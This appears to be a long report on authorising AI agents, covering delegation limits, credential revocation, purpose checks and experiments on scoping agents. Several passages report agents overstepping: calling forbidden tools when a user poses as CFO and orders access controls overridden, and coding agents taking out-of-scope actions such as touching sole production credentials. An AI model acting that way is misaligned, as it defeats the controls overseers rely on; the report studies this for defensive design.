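| Actions | Read, send email, edit supplier records, pay | Read, send email | Read |
| Forbidden combinations | Editing supplier records and paying | The manager's ban, plus reading confidential documents and sending email | Both bans |
| Access ends | When the manager changes jobs | When the dispute closes, or after 30 days | After 10 minutes |

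The first hand-over removes access to other suppliers' data and the power to edit records or make payments. The second removes the power to send email. Neither hand-over can remove a ban or extend the time limit. Muruaga applies the bans to the whole session, so two agents cannot evade a ban by each doing half of what it forbids. For example, the helper cannot read a confidential document for the agent to email out.

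The calculation narrows authority only as precisely as someone has defined the recipient's limits. If the helper's role permits reading email in general, the helper can read every email the agent can. To limit the helper to one invoice, someone has to specify that invoice.

### Conditions and ceilings

A token's contents stay fixed, but the conditions that justified it may change. Ibrahim and Li instead keep delegations in a central graph, which services consult when an agent makes a request. Each delegation is a link between two parties and can have a condition, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware". If the condition fails, the link does not count for that request. For example, a user could let an agent read her mailbox only while it runs inside the company network. Scopes also narrow along a chain of delegations.

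Storing permissions as links in a graph makes them simpler to withdraw, because removing a link affects the next check without anyone having to find old tokens. But every service must consult the graph, and someone must supply reliable facts for checking any conditions on a permission. A service can easily verify a network address, while it needs a current record of disputes to confirm that a dispute is still open.

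An agent may also change while its grant stays the same, for instance by saving new instructions to memory or switching to another model. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose fixing two limits when the user makes the grant. The *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change under which the grant stays in force. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent asks for no new access. The *effect ceiling* $B$ is the largest set of effects the agent can ever cause under the grant.

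The agent starts with less than the ceiling and can earn more, for example by passing tests. If $P_t^{\text{prop}}$ is the authority proposed for the agent at time $t$, what it actually gets is

$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B.$$

Good performance can therefore expand the agent's authority up to the ceiling the user has already approved, but only a new grant can raise that ceiling. Reducing the agent's authority requires no evidence. If the January grant had set the invoice agent's ceiling at its original four tools, the agent could not have gained the power to issue payments, however accurate its matching was.

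Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's effects stay within ceilings that users set, assuming that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected action and never underestimates its effects. The proof does not show that the ceiling is sensible. A company that expected the agent to take on more work might approve all nine tools in January, and the agent could then earn the payment tool without anyone reconsidering that approval. Zhang and Zhang also warn that the ceiling is the only firm guarantee when an agent can produce the evidence for its own promotion.

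### Withdrawing a credential

A service that can verify a token without contacting the issuer will keep accepting it after the issuer withdraws it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes two solutions, both of which slow the agent down. The service can check each token with the issuer, or tokens can last about five minutes so that the issuer can revoke one by refusing to refresh it. Revocation is harder when tokens can be narrowed without the issuer's involvement, because the issuer may not know who holds the narrowed copies. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes revocation along chains of such copies as "largely unsolved".

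The issuer can also notify services as soon as it withdraws access, using messages defined in the OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP). Otsuka and colleagues consider these messages especially important for agents, whose sessions often continue long after people stop supervising them.

An agent can keep its access even after a message revoking it has been delivered. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, set up eight gateways through which agents' calls reached files and a database. Two receivers each passed revocation messages on to four of the gateways. The researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the message, so the sender recorded a successful delivery. Of the 225 calls in the test, 112 were assigned to the disconnected gateways, which allowed them all,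 and each changed a file or the database.

The proportion was just under half because of how the researchers divided the calls, so it does not show how often this fault occurs. They also tested a live agent that could react to what happened. After a normal revocation it made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When revocation messages failed to reach the gateways, it made 344 calls, which produced 145 changes. Liu and colleagues conclude that revocation is complete only when every gateway has confirmed the block and separate monitoring shows no further changes over a set period.

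### Work that continues after withdrawal

Suppose that on Friday the company withdraws the invoice agent's authority to pay suppliers, but the agent has already scheduled a payment for Monday. The company revokes the agent's token, stops its process and receives confirmation that its task is cancelled. The payment can still go out if the payment provider checked the agent's authority when it accepted the instruction and doesn't check again on Monday.

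One solution is to check authority again when an action takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tests this and reports that it added at most 0.63 milliseconds to typical response times when requests ran one at a time. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, at least for a single service. It is harder to cover every service where the agent may have left work.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, define the state that the company needs to reach. They call it *quiescence*. For a given grant, it means that no service will accept any further action that relies on the grant, and that the company has accounted for everything accepted earlier. Other work may continue, and actions that a service had already accepted may still finish. Their protocol reaches this state in five steps:

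1. A central ledger retires the current version of the grant. From then on, nobody can use that version to issue or extend authority.
2. The system identifies every credential, task, queued message, timer and reservation that relies on the retired version.
3. Each service installs a *fence*, a rule that rejects any later action relying on that version. It issues a receipt for each action it accepted before the fence.
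4. The system matches every piece of work sent between services to a record that the recipient accepted it, rejected it or let it expire. Without this step, two services could each report that they had no work left while a message was travelling between them.
5. Each service signs a report, and a verifier combines the reports. The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" if it finds live work, or "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. Waiting a long time never turns missing evidence into success.

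Some of the remaining work may also be covered by another grant. For example, a shared helper might serve both the invoice agent and the purchasing team. Shutting it down would interrupt the purchasing team, but letting it continue unchanged could leave the withdrawn authority in use. Zhu and Wang allow work to continue only if it switches explicitly to a grant that is still valid and sufficient on its own.

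Tests of the protocol covered 17 cases, several of which involved an action that a worker had scheduled before the shutdown. Cancelling the task did not stop the action in either of two runs, and retiring the grant without a fence did not stop it in a third. Retiring the grant and installing a fence stopped it in both of the runs that tried this. The tests ran locally without outside services, so they support the protocol's logic but don't show that payment or email providers would install such fences. If a provider doesn't install one and offers no other reliable evidence, the company gets an "indeterminate" result and would have to contact the provider and cancel Monday's payment itself.

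### The same permissions can require different decisions

A company needs more than a list of current permissions to know what should stop when it withdraws an agent's authority. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares two organisations in which the same two agents have the same permissions. In the first organisation, one agent is authorised by the organisation and in turn authorises the other to export data. The second organisation has the same arrangement but has also authorised the exporting agent directly. If both organisations revoke the first agent's authority, the export must stop in the first organisation but may go ahead in the second.

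An access review that lists only current permissions would show no difference between the two systems. Choi and colleagues calculate how much information such a list can hide. Suppose an organisation authorises the first of $N$ agents, and each agent authorises the next. Adding a direct grant from anyone in this chain to an agent further along changes nobody's current access. There are $N(N-1)/2$ possible grants of this kind, and each may or may not exist, so at least

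$$2^{N(N-1)/2}$$

different sets of grants produce the same current permissions. For ten agents, that is about 35 trillion. For any two of these sets, some series of revocations would leave an agent with access under one but not the other. The record that distinguishes them needs only 45 bits, so storage is not the difficulty. The company just has to keep the record of who authorised whom.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could make these decisions. They created pairs of cases with identical current permissions and the same later revocation, but opposite correct answers. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly. Given a 256-token extract of the history, three open-weight models got none of 16 pairs right and a fourth got two. When they also received the correct decision from a trusted source, three got all 16 right and one got 15. This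 improvement mostly shows that the models can use an answer they are given.

The more capable GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right with the full history and none with the extract. Each pair required opposite answers, but its two extracts were identical, so no consistent method could have got both right. The second result therefore shows that condensing an agent's history can remove the information that a later revocation requires, but it reveals little about the model's reasoning.

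In another test, models kept their own notes as events arrived. Using those notes, Qwen3.6 answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly and Gemma 4 answered 61. With an exact record of the grants, they answered 94 and 88 correctly. The exact record would have fit in the space allowed for notes, so lack of space doesn't explain the gap.

In the last experiment, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two sets of 128 cases. All eight took effect when the system relied on the model's decision alone, but none did when a separate gate checked each action against a trusted record. Qwen answered no complete pair correctly in either set, so the gate did not improve the model's judgement. For the invoice agent, this supports keeping the record of grants outside the model and having the payment service check it.

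### What standards bodies have adopted

Most of these mechanisms are research designs, so a company can't expect an outside service to support them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has begun work on agents. The IETF's page for the draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* shows that a working group has adopted it, and it now continues as "draft-ietf-wimse-aims". The group has agreed to develop the text, but adoption doesn't make it a standard.

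The July 2026 version of a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), whose employers include AWS, OpenAI and Okta, describes how to apply existing standards to agents. It has a section on an agent's "mission", but it defines no new protocol and has informational status, so it seems unlikely to make services check whether a task has finished.

The OAuth working group has also adopted a draft on using proof of identity from one system to get an access token for another company's service. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists a version from May 2026. The draft could help an agent work across companies, but it covers how the agent gets access rather than when that access should end.

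The drafts that come closer to recording an agent's task were only individual proposals when published. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) would have tokens record the task, its constraints and the chain of delegation. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would add fields naming the agent and the principal it acts for. Kumar's draft, which includes narrower delegation through token exchange, is also an individual proposal.

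The OpenID Foundation's work is further along. Its Shared Signals Framework, which carries CAEP messages, has working software. Liu and colleagues used it in their tests through Keycloak, an open-source identity server whose support for the framework is still experimental. The framework covers how a revocation message is delivered, but not whether every gateway acts on it. NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites, and is preparing its control overlays for agents. Neither effort has yet produced a standard for agents' credentials that companies could adopt.

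### Interrupted work or lingering access

Ending access promptly can stop useful work. *Nexus* (2026) reports a small test in which a phone had to carry out queued commands. With a working credential it completed all six. When the server replaced the credential partway through, the phone completed none of six and stopped synchronising until someone paired it again.

Santos-Grueiro measured a similar loss on coding tasks in real repositories. Agents completed 31 of 42 tasks when PORTICO withdrew access at the end of each step, and all 42 when they kept their access until the end. Some failures occurred because the rules ended access too early or provided no way to restore it, and others because the model did not ask for access again. Better rules could probably prevent some of these failures, but a company that adopted such a system today should expect some tasks to fail.

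Muruaga also found that the system reduced agents' task performance by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two settings. The system applies several other checks, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of narrowing alone.

As with mistakes in access reviews, staff will usually notice interrupted work much sooner than leftover access. This favours ending access early when an action, such as a payment, is hard to reverse and staff can restore access quickly. The case is weaker for permission to read ordinary invoices, where an interruption might do more harm than leftover access.

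Withdrawing an agent's authority between two related actions can leave, for example, a supplier's record updated but the payment unsent. For a planned withdrawal, the company could let the agent finish the current step and then block the next one. If the company suspects an attack, it should block everything immediately and repair the unfinished work afterwards. Microsoft advises companies to practise disabling agents and reversing their actions before they need to.

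The company could therefore let the agent's permission to read invoices renew each day, but allow payments only while a dispute is open and only once per dispute. The payment service could check both conditions, but it could not tell whether a payment was for that dispute unless the company had described the purpose in terms that software could compare with the payment.

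## Definitions of purpose that a computer can check

To tell whether a payment serves a purpose, software needs a definition of serving a purpose. Computer scientists have worked on this since the early 2000s, mostly to enforce privacy rules on human staff. They have proposed labelling data with purposes, asking whether an action belongs to a good plan, comparing actions with a known sequence of steps, and testing whether the result depends only on information that the purpose covers. If the invoice agent has to settle a dispute with a supplier over the price on one invoice, for example, these four definitions lead to quite different checks on its work.

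### Purposes as labels

*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed storing purposes alongside the data. In its example of an online bookshop, each customer record lists the purposes the customer has agreed to, such as "purchase" or "recommendations". Every database query must state a purpose. Before running a query, the database checks that the person making it may use the stated purpose and that the purpose covers each type of data requested. While running the query, it hides the records of customers who did not agree to that purpose. Afterwards, it compares the results with those of past queries of the same kind.

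The comparison with past queries is meant to catch people who state a false purpose. A customer service employee who wants to steal email addresses can state "purchase", and the earlier checks would let the query through because customer service reads addresses for that purpose every day. The comparison might stop the query if customer service normally opens only unfulfilled orders and fewer than 1,000 records a day, but an employee who looked up a single address would not stand out. Agrawal and colleagues offered this as a rough design for others to develop, not a working system.

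Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, give a more exact rule. Purposes form a tree, with general ones at the top and specific ones below. Each item of data has a set $A$ of allowed purposes and a set $P$ of prohibited ones. Let $A^{\downarrow}$ contain the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree. Let $P^{\updownarrow}$ contain the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them. A request with stated purpose $a$ complies if

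$$a \in A^{\downarrow} \quad\text{and}\quad a \notin P^{\updownarrow}.$$

A prohibition on one purpose also applies to the more general purposes above it, because they include it. Suppose the company's tree has "company business" at the top, with "accounts payable" and "purchasing" below. Accounts payable divides into matching, disputes and payments. Purchasing divides into price negotiation and ranking suppliers' account managers. The company labels supplier correspondence as usable for all company business except ranking account managers.

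| Purpose the agent states | Result |
|---|---|
| Disputes | Allowed, because it falls under company business and is neither above nor below ranking |
| Ranking account managers | Refused, because the label prohibits it |
| Purchasing | Refused, because purchasing includes ranking |
| Price negotiation | Allowed, because it sits beside ranking in the tree |

The check is simple and can run before every access, but it relies on the requester to state the purpose honestly. Byun and Li acknowledge in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* that this alone requires "complete trust on the users", so their system also checks the stated purpose against the user's role. For example, a company could let members of its e-marketing team state "service updates" only if their duties include sending them, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. A user can then gain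 access by stating a false purpose only if their role permits that purpose.

That is a weak limit on the invoice agent. By October its role would permit matching, disputes, payments and contract searches, so it could read correspondence "for disputes" and then use it for something else. Each new job also adds a purpose the agent can state and still pass the check, so the check becomes less useful as the agent takes on more jobs and the company needs it more.

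Byun and Li also consider ways to determine the purpose without asking the user. An organisation can register a purpose for each application, which suits a program with one narrow function but not a complex one that uses data for several purposes. A system could also infer the purpose from the user's role, the data, the application and the time of day, though Byun and Li warn that this may be difficult to do accurately and efficiently. Both methods would work poorly for a general-purpose agent, since the same program does many jobs at all hours.

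Labels can also follow data through a program. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) describes a method by Hayati and Abadi in which programmers label each input with the purposes it may serve and each piece of code with the purpose it serves. The compiler reports an error if information could flow from an input to code whose purpose the input may not serve. Nobody has to state a purpose at the time of access, but the check depends on programmers choosing the right labels, and a piece of code keeps its label in all circumstances. Using such labels across a very large organisation could make enforcement more consistent, but it would still depend on those choices. A label on a language model's code would also not distinguish between an agent's tasks, because the same model handles all of them.

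### Purposes as plans

A label doesn't define when an action is "for" settling a dispute. Tschantz and colleagues say an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. The plan need not succeed, so searching the contracts archive can be for settling a dispute even if the search finds nothing.

To check this, an auditor builds a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of choices with uncertain results. The model has a set of states and a set of actions. For each action $a$ in state $q$, it gives the probability $t(q' \mid q,a)$ of moving to state $q'$ and a reward $r_p(q,a)$ for how much the action advances purpose $p$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards worth less. A strategy $\sigma$ selects one action in each state, and its expected value starting from state $q$ is

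$$V(\sigma,q)=r_p(q,\sigma(q))+\gamma\sum_{q'}t(q' \mid q,\sigma(q))\,V(\sigma,q').$$

The best strategies are those with the highest value. Tschantz and colleagues also exclude a strategy if leaving out some of its actions would produce an equally good one. Without this condition, an agent could settle the dispute and then keep reading correspondence indefinitely, because the extra reading would not change the total reward.

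An action can be unnecessary without being redundant. Suppose the agreed price appears in both the contract and an old email. Opening the contract is unnecessary, because the agent could use the email instead. But if the agent opens only the contract, that step is not redundant, because removing it and changing nothing else would leave the dispute unsettled.

Now suppose the agent begins by reading the purchase order. Settling the dispute is worth 10, every other action is worth 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the purchase order states the agreed price, settling at once is worth 10. Searching the contracts archive first would delay the settlement by one step and reduce its value to 0.9 × 10 = 9, so an agent planning only to settle the dispute would skip the search. If only the contract states the price, the agent has to search before settling, which is worth 9, whereas stopping is worth 0.

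The auditor compares these plans with the log. Let $B_p$ be every course of action that one of the best strategies for purpose $p$ could produce, and let $L$ be every course of action that could have produced the log. If

$$L \cap B_p = \varnothing,$$

the agent cannot have been planning only for $p$, provided that the model is right. A log in which the purchase order stated the price and the agent searched the archive anyway would meet this condition.

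The company can catch the unnecessary search only if the log records what the agent found in the purchase order as well as which tools it called. A log that lists only "read purchase order, search contracts, settle" doesn't show whether the price was missing from the purchase order. If it was, the search may have been part of the best plan.

Even a complete log cannot prove that the agent had the right purpose, because the same actions may be the best plan for another purpose. Tschantz and colleagues describe a physician who sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice that he owns. If the X-ray already gave him the diagnosis, sending it was redundant, and he cannot have done it for treatment. But if he needed the practice's test to reach a diagnosis, he would have sent the X-ray whether he was planning for treatment or for profit. Similarly, when the invoice agent searches for a missing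 price, it might also be collecting prices for the head of purchasing to use against another supplier.

Tschantz and colleagues think that compliance is practically impossible to prove, but that this matters little because the person has at least done what someone with the right purpose would do. This is reasonable if the log also covers what happens to the information later. If the agent can pass the prices on through a system that keeps no log, an honest-looking search gives the company little assurance.

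The proof is reversed for a prohibited purpose. Suppose the agent must not use correspondence to rank account managers. If no plan for ranking them could have produced the log, the agent has complied. If such a plan could have produced it, the auditor still doesn't know whether the agent complied. Tschantz and colleagues suggest concentrating on logs that fit a prohibited purpose but no permitted one, because a log that also fits a permitted purpose gives the person being audited a plausible defence.

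The main weakness of this approach is that it depends heavily on the model. Someone has to list the possible states, estimate the probabilities and put a value on each result, and small changes to any of these can reverse the verdict. In the invoice example, suppose the purchase order sometimes gives an outdated price, a wrong settlement is worth 0, and the archive always has the correct price. If the purchase order is wrong more than 10 per cent of the time, settling at once is worth less than 9, and the search that previously counted as a violation becomes part of the best plan.

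The definition also assumes that people plan perfectly. Tschantz and colleagues accept that this standard is too high and that an auditor may end up investigating people who merely planned badly. An auditor of agents based on language models would have the same problem. In the email benchmark described earlier, models gathered private material because it would improve the draft, so an unneeded search may well be an attempt to do the assigned job.

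Acting for several purposes at once causes further problems. In another of their examples, a man in Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington. He would drive to either alone, but he can attend both only by flying. Under their definition, each flight is for both purposes, so the conference might have to reimburse his flight to the business meeting, which seems wrong. A company that wants disputes settled both cheaply and on good terms with suppliers would have a similar problem deciding which of the agent's actions served which aim.

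Tschantz and colleagues see a case for rules that don't depend on motives, because motives are easy to deny. A hospital can forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices. The invoice company can likewise forbid an agent to both edit a supplier's bank details and pay that supplier. The company can enforce this separation of duties without determining what the agent was trying to achieve.

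### Purposes as workflows

Many organisations already document their routine work as *workflows*, which set out the tasks, their order and who performs them. *Purpose Control* (Petković, Prandi and Zannone, 2011) represents each purpose by the workflow that an organisation uses to achieve it. *On Purpose and by Necessity* does the same to audit GDPR compliance. Each request names a task and the case it belongs to, such as the treatment of a particular patient. Software then replays the logged actions against the workflow to check whether they form a valid run.

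In an example from Petković and colleagues, a cardiologist treats patients and also recruits them for a clinical trial. He could open a patient's record, state that it was for treatment and use it for the trial. But in the treatment workflow, a cardiologist sees a patient only after a general practitioner refers them, so the replay fails if he opens the record of a patient who wasn't referred to him.

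Automatic replay is useful because people cannot inspect every access. Petković and colleagues give the example of the Geneva University Hospitals, where staff open more than 20,000 records a day. Their algorithm follows the log one step at a time instead of listing all valid runs in advance. That list could be endless because a cardiologist may keep ordering tests until the results allow a diagnosis.

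Replay would not catch the cardiologist if the patient really had been referred to him, because reading the record would then be a normal part of treatment. He could remember what he read and use it for the trial. Later methods examine more of the evidence. Mozafari Mehr, Medeiros de Carvalho and van Dongen (2021), in *Detecting Privacy, Data and Control-Flow Deviations in Business Processes*, check the order of tasks, the use of data and the privacy rules together, which can reveal deviations that separate checks miss. *Linking data and process perspectives for conformance analysis* also combines data use with the order of tasks, and its evaluation included a case study with real event data. Neither approach can detect what someone does with information outside the recorded systems.

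### Refusing a step that leads nowhere

Replaying a log detects misuse after it has happened. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise, 2015) instead describes a way to check each request before granting it. A request is granted only if the user is permitted to perform this action on this data for the stated purpose, and the purpose can still be achieved afterwards.

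Let $\sigma$ be the sequence of requests already granted, $r$ the new request, and $W$ the set of all sequences that complete the workflow while obeying the permissions and other rules. The system grants $r$ only if there is some future sequence $\sigma'$ such that

$$\sigma, r, \sigma' \in W.$$

For the invoice agent, the workflow might be to open the dispute, read the invoice and the emails about it, propose a settlement, obtain approval, pay and close the dispute. The company adds a rule that whoever proposes a settlement may not approve it. It can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order. For example, $\neg\text{pay}\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{approve}$ means no payment may occur before approval.

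Suppose the agent has permission to perform every action in the table, so that each request passes an ordinary permission check.

| Situation | Request | Can the workflow still finish properly? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dispute is open and a manager can approve settlements | Read emails about the invoice | Yes | Granted |
| The agent has proposed a settlement | Approve that settlement | No, because someone else must approve it | Refused |
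| Nobody has approved the settlement | Pay the supplier | No, because approval must come first | Refused |
| The dispute is closed | Read the emails again | No, because the workflow has no further steps | Refused |
| Nobody except the agent has authority to approve settlements | Open a dispute | No, because nobody could approve the agent's proposal | Refused |

The last row shows how looking ahead can protect data. If the system didn't look ahead, the agent could read all the correspondence before anyone discovered that the dispute could not be settled. De Masellis and colleagues give a similar example of a company that finds jobs for students. One employee must interview the student and a different employee must search for suitable jobs. If Bob is the only employee with permission to do either task, the system refuses his request to hold the interview, so he never sees the student's data.

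A workflow also ends when the task does, whereas an OAuth token expires at a set time. Once the dispute closes, the system refuses further requests in that case, even if the agent's credential is valid for months more. The agent must not be able to evade this by opening new disputes at will, so the company could require a new complaint from a supplier or an instruction from accounts staff before a case can start.

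Looking ahead can take a lot of computation. For each request, the system may have to search for a way to assign people to the remaining tasks without breaking any rule. De Masellis and colleagues show that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the workflow and its rules. One factor in their bound is the number of people raised to the power of the number of rules about who may do which tasks. With 50 people, this factor is 2,500 for two such rules and 312.5 million for five. The invoice company's workflow, with few steps and one such rule, should be manageable. The system can also compute in advance the part that depends only on the workflow, then adapt it when permissions change.

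Writing the workflow is probably the greater obstacle. If a supplier sends an unexpected delivery note, the agent may need to consult warehouse records, and a strict workflow won't allow it. Companies use agents partly because they can deal with such surprises. But if the company adds a step that allows the agent to "read any relevant document", the workflow no longer does much to limit what the agent reads.

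The check also requires every request to pass through one central system. De Masellis and colleagues consider this reasonable for services on a shared cloud platform, but the invoice agent works with an email service, a payment provider and perhaps other agents, any of which could handle data outside that system's control.

### A payment date that depends on a bank balance

An agent can read only permitted data and follow every step of a workflow, and still let the wrong information influence what it does. Suppose the invoice agent settles disputes by promising to pay within 30 days when the company's bank balance is high and within 60 days when it is low. The agent can see the balance because it also issues payments, but it has no reason to use the balance when settling a dispute. A supplier who noticed the pattern could tell when the company was short of cash.

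*Noninterference* is a standard requirement in computer security that secret inputs must not affect public outputs. Applied to purpose, it means that what an agent discloses may depend only on information that its purpose covers. Let $c$ be the information covered by the dispute, such as the invoice, the purchase order and the emails about them. Let $u$ be everything else the agent can see, including the bank balance, and let $f(c,u)$ be the message it sends. For now, suppose the agent always sends the same message when given the same information. The requirement is then

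$$f(c,u)=f(c,u') \quad\text{for all } c, u \text{ and } u'.$$

A single message cannot violate this equation, because the equation compares two messages. Suppose an agent promises to pay the supplier in 60 days. Another agent, which always promised 60 days in this dispute whatever the balance, would send the same message without breaking the rule. A monitor that sees only this message therefore cannot distinguish an agent that breaks the rule from one that follows it. The violation can be detected only by comparing two runs with the same dispute but different balances, and finding that the agent promised 30 days in one and 60 in the other.

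Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that a monitor judging an AI agent's runs one at a time cannot detect violations of this kind without raising false alarms.

A log entry recording that the agent had looked up the balance also would not establish whether the balance affected its promise, because the agent might have looked it up to make an unrelated payment. Blocking every message after the agent has seen the balance would prevent the leak but would also block many harmless messages.

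The rule can allow the agent to use part of a fact. The company might want the agent to base its promise on whether the company can afford to pay within 30 days, but not on the exact balance. The yes-or-no answer then belongs to $c$ and the amount to $u$. Two runs with different balances must produce the same promise if the company can afford to pay in both, but the promises may differ if it can afford to pay in only one.

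### Testing in pairs and withholding data

The company can look for such violations by *paired testing*. It copies a dispute into a test environment, runs the agent twice, changing only the balance, and compares the results. It first has to decide which differences matter. A different payment date would matter, but a different greeting probably would not.

Agents based on language models can also give different answers to identical inputs, so one pair of runs may differ by chance. The company then has to compare how often each answer occurs. Suppose the agent promises 30 days in 50 per cent of runs with a high balance and 40 per cent with a low one. With $n$ runs at each balance, the standard error of the difference is

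$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.6}{n}}=\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The company would need about 200 runs at each balance for that 10-point difference to equal two standard errors. This is feasible for a few important facts, but not for everything the agent can see in every kind of dispute. A successful test also covers only the cases the company tried.

Withholding the balance is a stronger remedy, because a message cannot depend on information that never reaches the agent. Agrawal and colleagues similarly wanted databases to give each query only the values it needs for its purpose. They point out that the need for one value may depend on another. For example, a lender might need to know a mortgage applicant's assets only if the applicant's salary is below a certain level. A database can also store less detail, recording only whether someone has children if no query needs the number.

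The invoice company could have the payment service check the balance and tell the agent only whether a payment succeeded. The agent would still learn a little about the company's finances from that answer, and might learn more from other suppliers' emails complaining of late payment. Withholding a fact works only if the company also considers how the agent could infer it. Keeping separate memories for payments and disputes, as the Spanish regulator's guidance suggests, would help prevent a balance learned in one activity from reappearing in the other.

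Noninterference is narrower than the ordinary idea of serving a purpose. It limits what can influence an agent's messages or actions, but doesn't test whether those actions are correct. An agent that pays the same invoice twice by mistake would still satisfy the rule if it used only information about that invoice.

### Who writes the specification

All four definitions require people to make decisions about purpose before software can check anything. They differ in what people must specify and what evidence the software uses.

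| Definition | What people must specify | What the check observes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Data managers label the data and build the purpose tree; administrators decide which roles may state which purposes | The data's label, the stated purpose and the requester's role | A false statement of a purpose that the role permits |
| Plans | An auditor models the possible states, actions, probabilities and rewards | A log of what happened | An improper motive that would have led to the same actions |
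| Workflows | People who know the work set out its tasks, order and staffing rules | The sequence of requests, either beforehand or in a log | Misuse of information that someone obtained through a valid step |
| Dependence | Someone decides which information the purpose covers and which differences in output matter | Results from two or more runs | A harmful action based only on proper information |

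Lawyers may also have to contribute when the purpose comes from legislation. *Formalizing Privacy Laws for License Generation and Data Repository Decision Automation* (Altman, Chong and Wood, 2019) describes a system under development for archives of research data. Legal experts write memoranda on how a law applies to depositing and releasing datasets, and the team turns these into logical rules. A researcher who wants to deposit data answers plain-language questions. Depending on the answers, the system permits the deposit and generates a licence, rejects the request or refers it to a person.

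Altman and colleagues made the task manageable by covering only one kind of institution and encoding only the cases in which the law clearly permits or forbids an action. The same approach could handle the easier questions about an agent's use of personal data, but it would have to refer many others to a person because the GDPR's compatibility test gives its five factors no fixed weights. Their system also relies on researchers to answer truthfully, though researchers must affirm their answers and so are responsible for them.

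The invoice company could reasonably use different definitions for different parts of the agent's work. Payments involve few steps in a known order and can be hard to reverse, so a workflow is worth writing for them. Supplier correspondence is too varied for a strict workflow, but the company could label it and withhold unrelated financial information from the agent that reads it. An auditor would probably model plans only when investigating a suspicious case, because the model takes a lot of work to build.

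These measures suit jobs that the company does often enough to describe in advance. But accounts staff can also give the agent a new task in one sentence, and nobody will write a workflow for something that takes five minutes. Software would then have to derive the limits from the request itself. Some systems try to do this with *intent certificates*, which are short-lived records of the actions a request justifies.

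## Experiments that limit agents to the current request

The easiest way to limit an agent to one task is to add a few sentences to its prompt describing what the task allows. For a five-minute job, this may be the only limit anyone sets. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such instructions help a good deal, but not reliably enough to protect a payment tool from misuse.

### Telling an agent which tools it may use

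Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested three models on 200 tasks. Each task gave the agent one role, such as analytics, and steered it towards a tool from another department, such as one that issues refunds. The agent had between 71 and 182 tools. In one condition, it received the full list of tools and no guidance. In another, it also received a list of the tools it was allowed to use and an instruction to use no others. In the last, a proxy (a program between the agent and its tools) removed the forbidden tools from the full list before the model received it. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent called a forbidden tool.

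| Model | No guidance | Allowed tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design because a model can't pick a tool that isn't on its list, and the proxy checks each call again in case the model names a hidden tool.

The other figures don't measure everyday rates, because every task was adversarial. In some tasks, the user claimed to be the chief financial officer and told the agent to override the access controls. The test also forced the model to call a tool every time. In a separate test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With only the instruction to restrain it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99 per cent of cases, so being forced to call a tool may explain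 much of its 11.5 per cent. Qwen made no call in 35 per cent and Llama in 13 per cent, though many of their calls may have gone to permitted tools. All three models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

The proxy filters tools by the agent's role. It would hide refund tools from an analytics agent, but it would show the invoice agent all nine of its October tools for every task, because all nine belong to its role.

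On ordinary requests, agents exceed their limits much less often when the prompt states them. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents jobs such as tidying a directory that held some junk files and the only copy of a set of production credentials. Each prompt had two versions, identical except that only one stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took an out-of-scope action in none of the runs with that statement and in 17.1 per cent of the runs without it. Removing the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points on every model that the researchers compared across agents.

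The software around the model matters too, but the evidence conflicts on how. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the agent framework OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in at most 4.5 per cent of runs. Three products that were more permissive overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. *SNARE* (2026), which adapted its scenarios to provoke overstepping, reports rates from 4.8 to 57.2 per cent across 20 pairings of framework and model. The highest rate came from OpenHands running the model GLM-5. One benchmark is therefore not enough to show that a framework will keep a company's agents within bounds.

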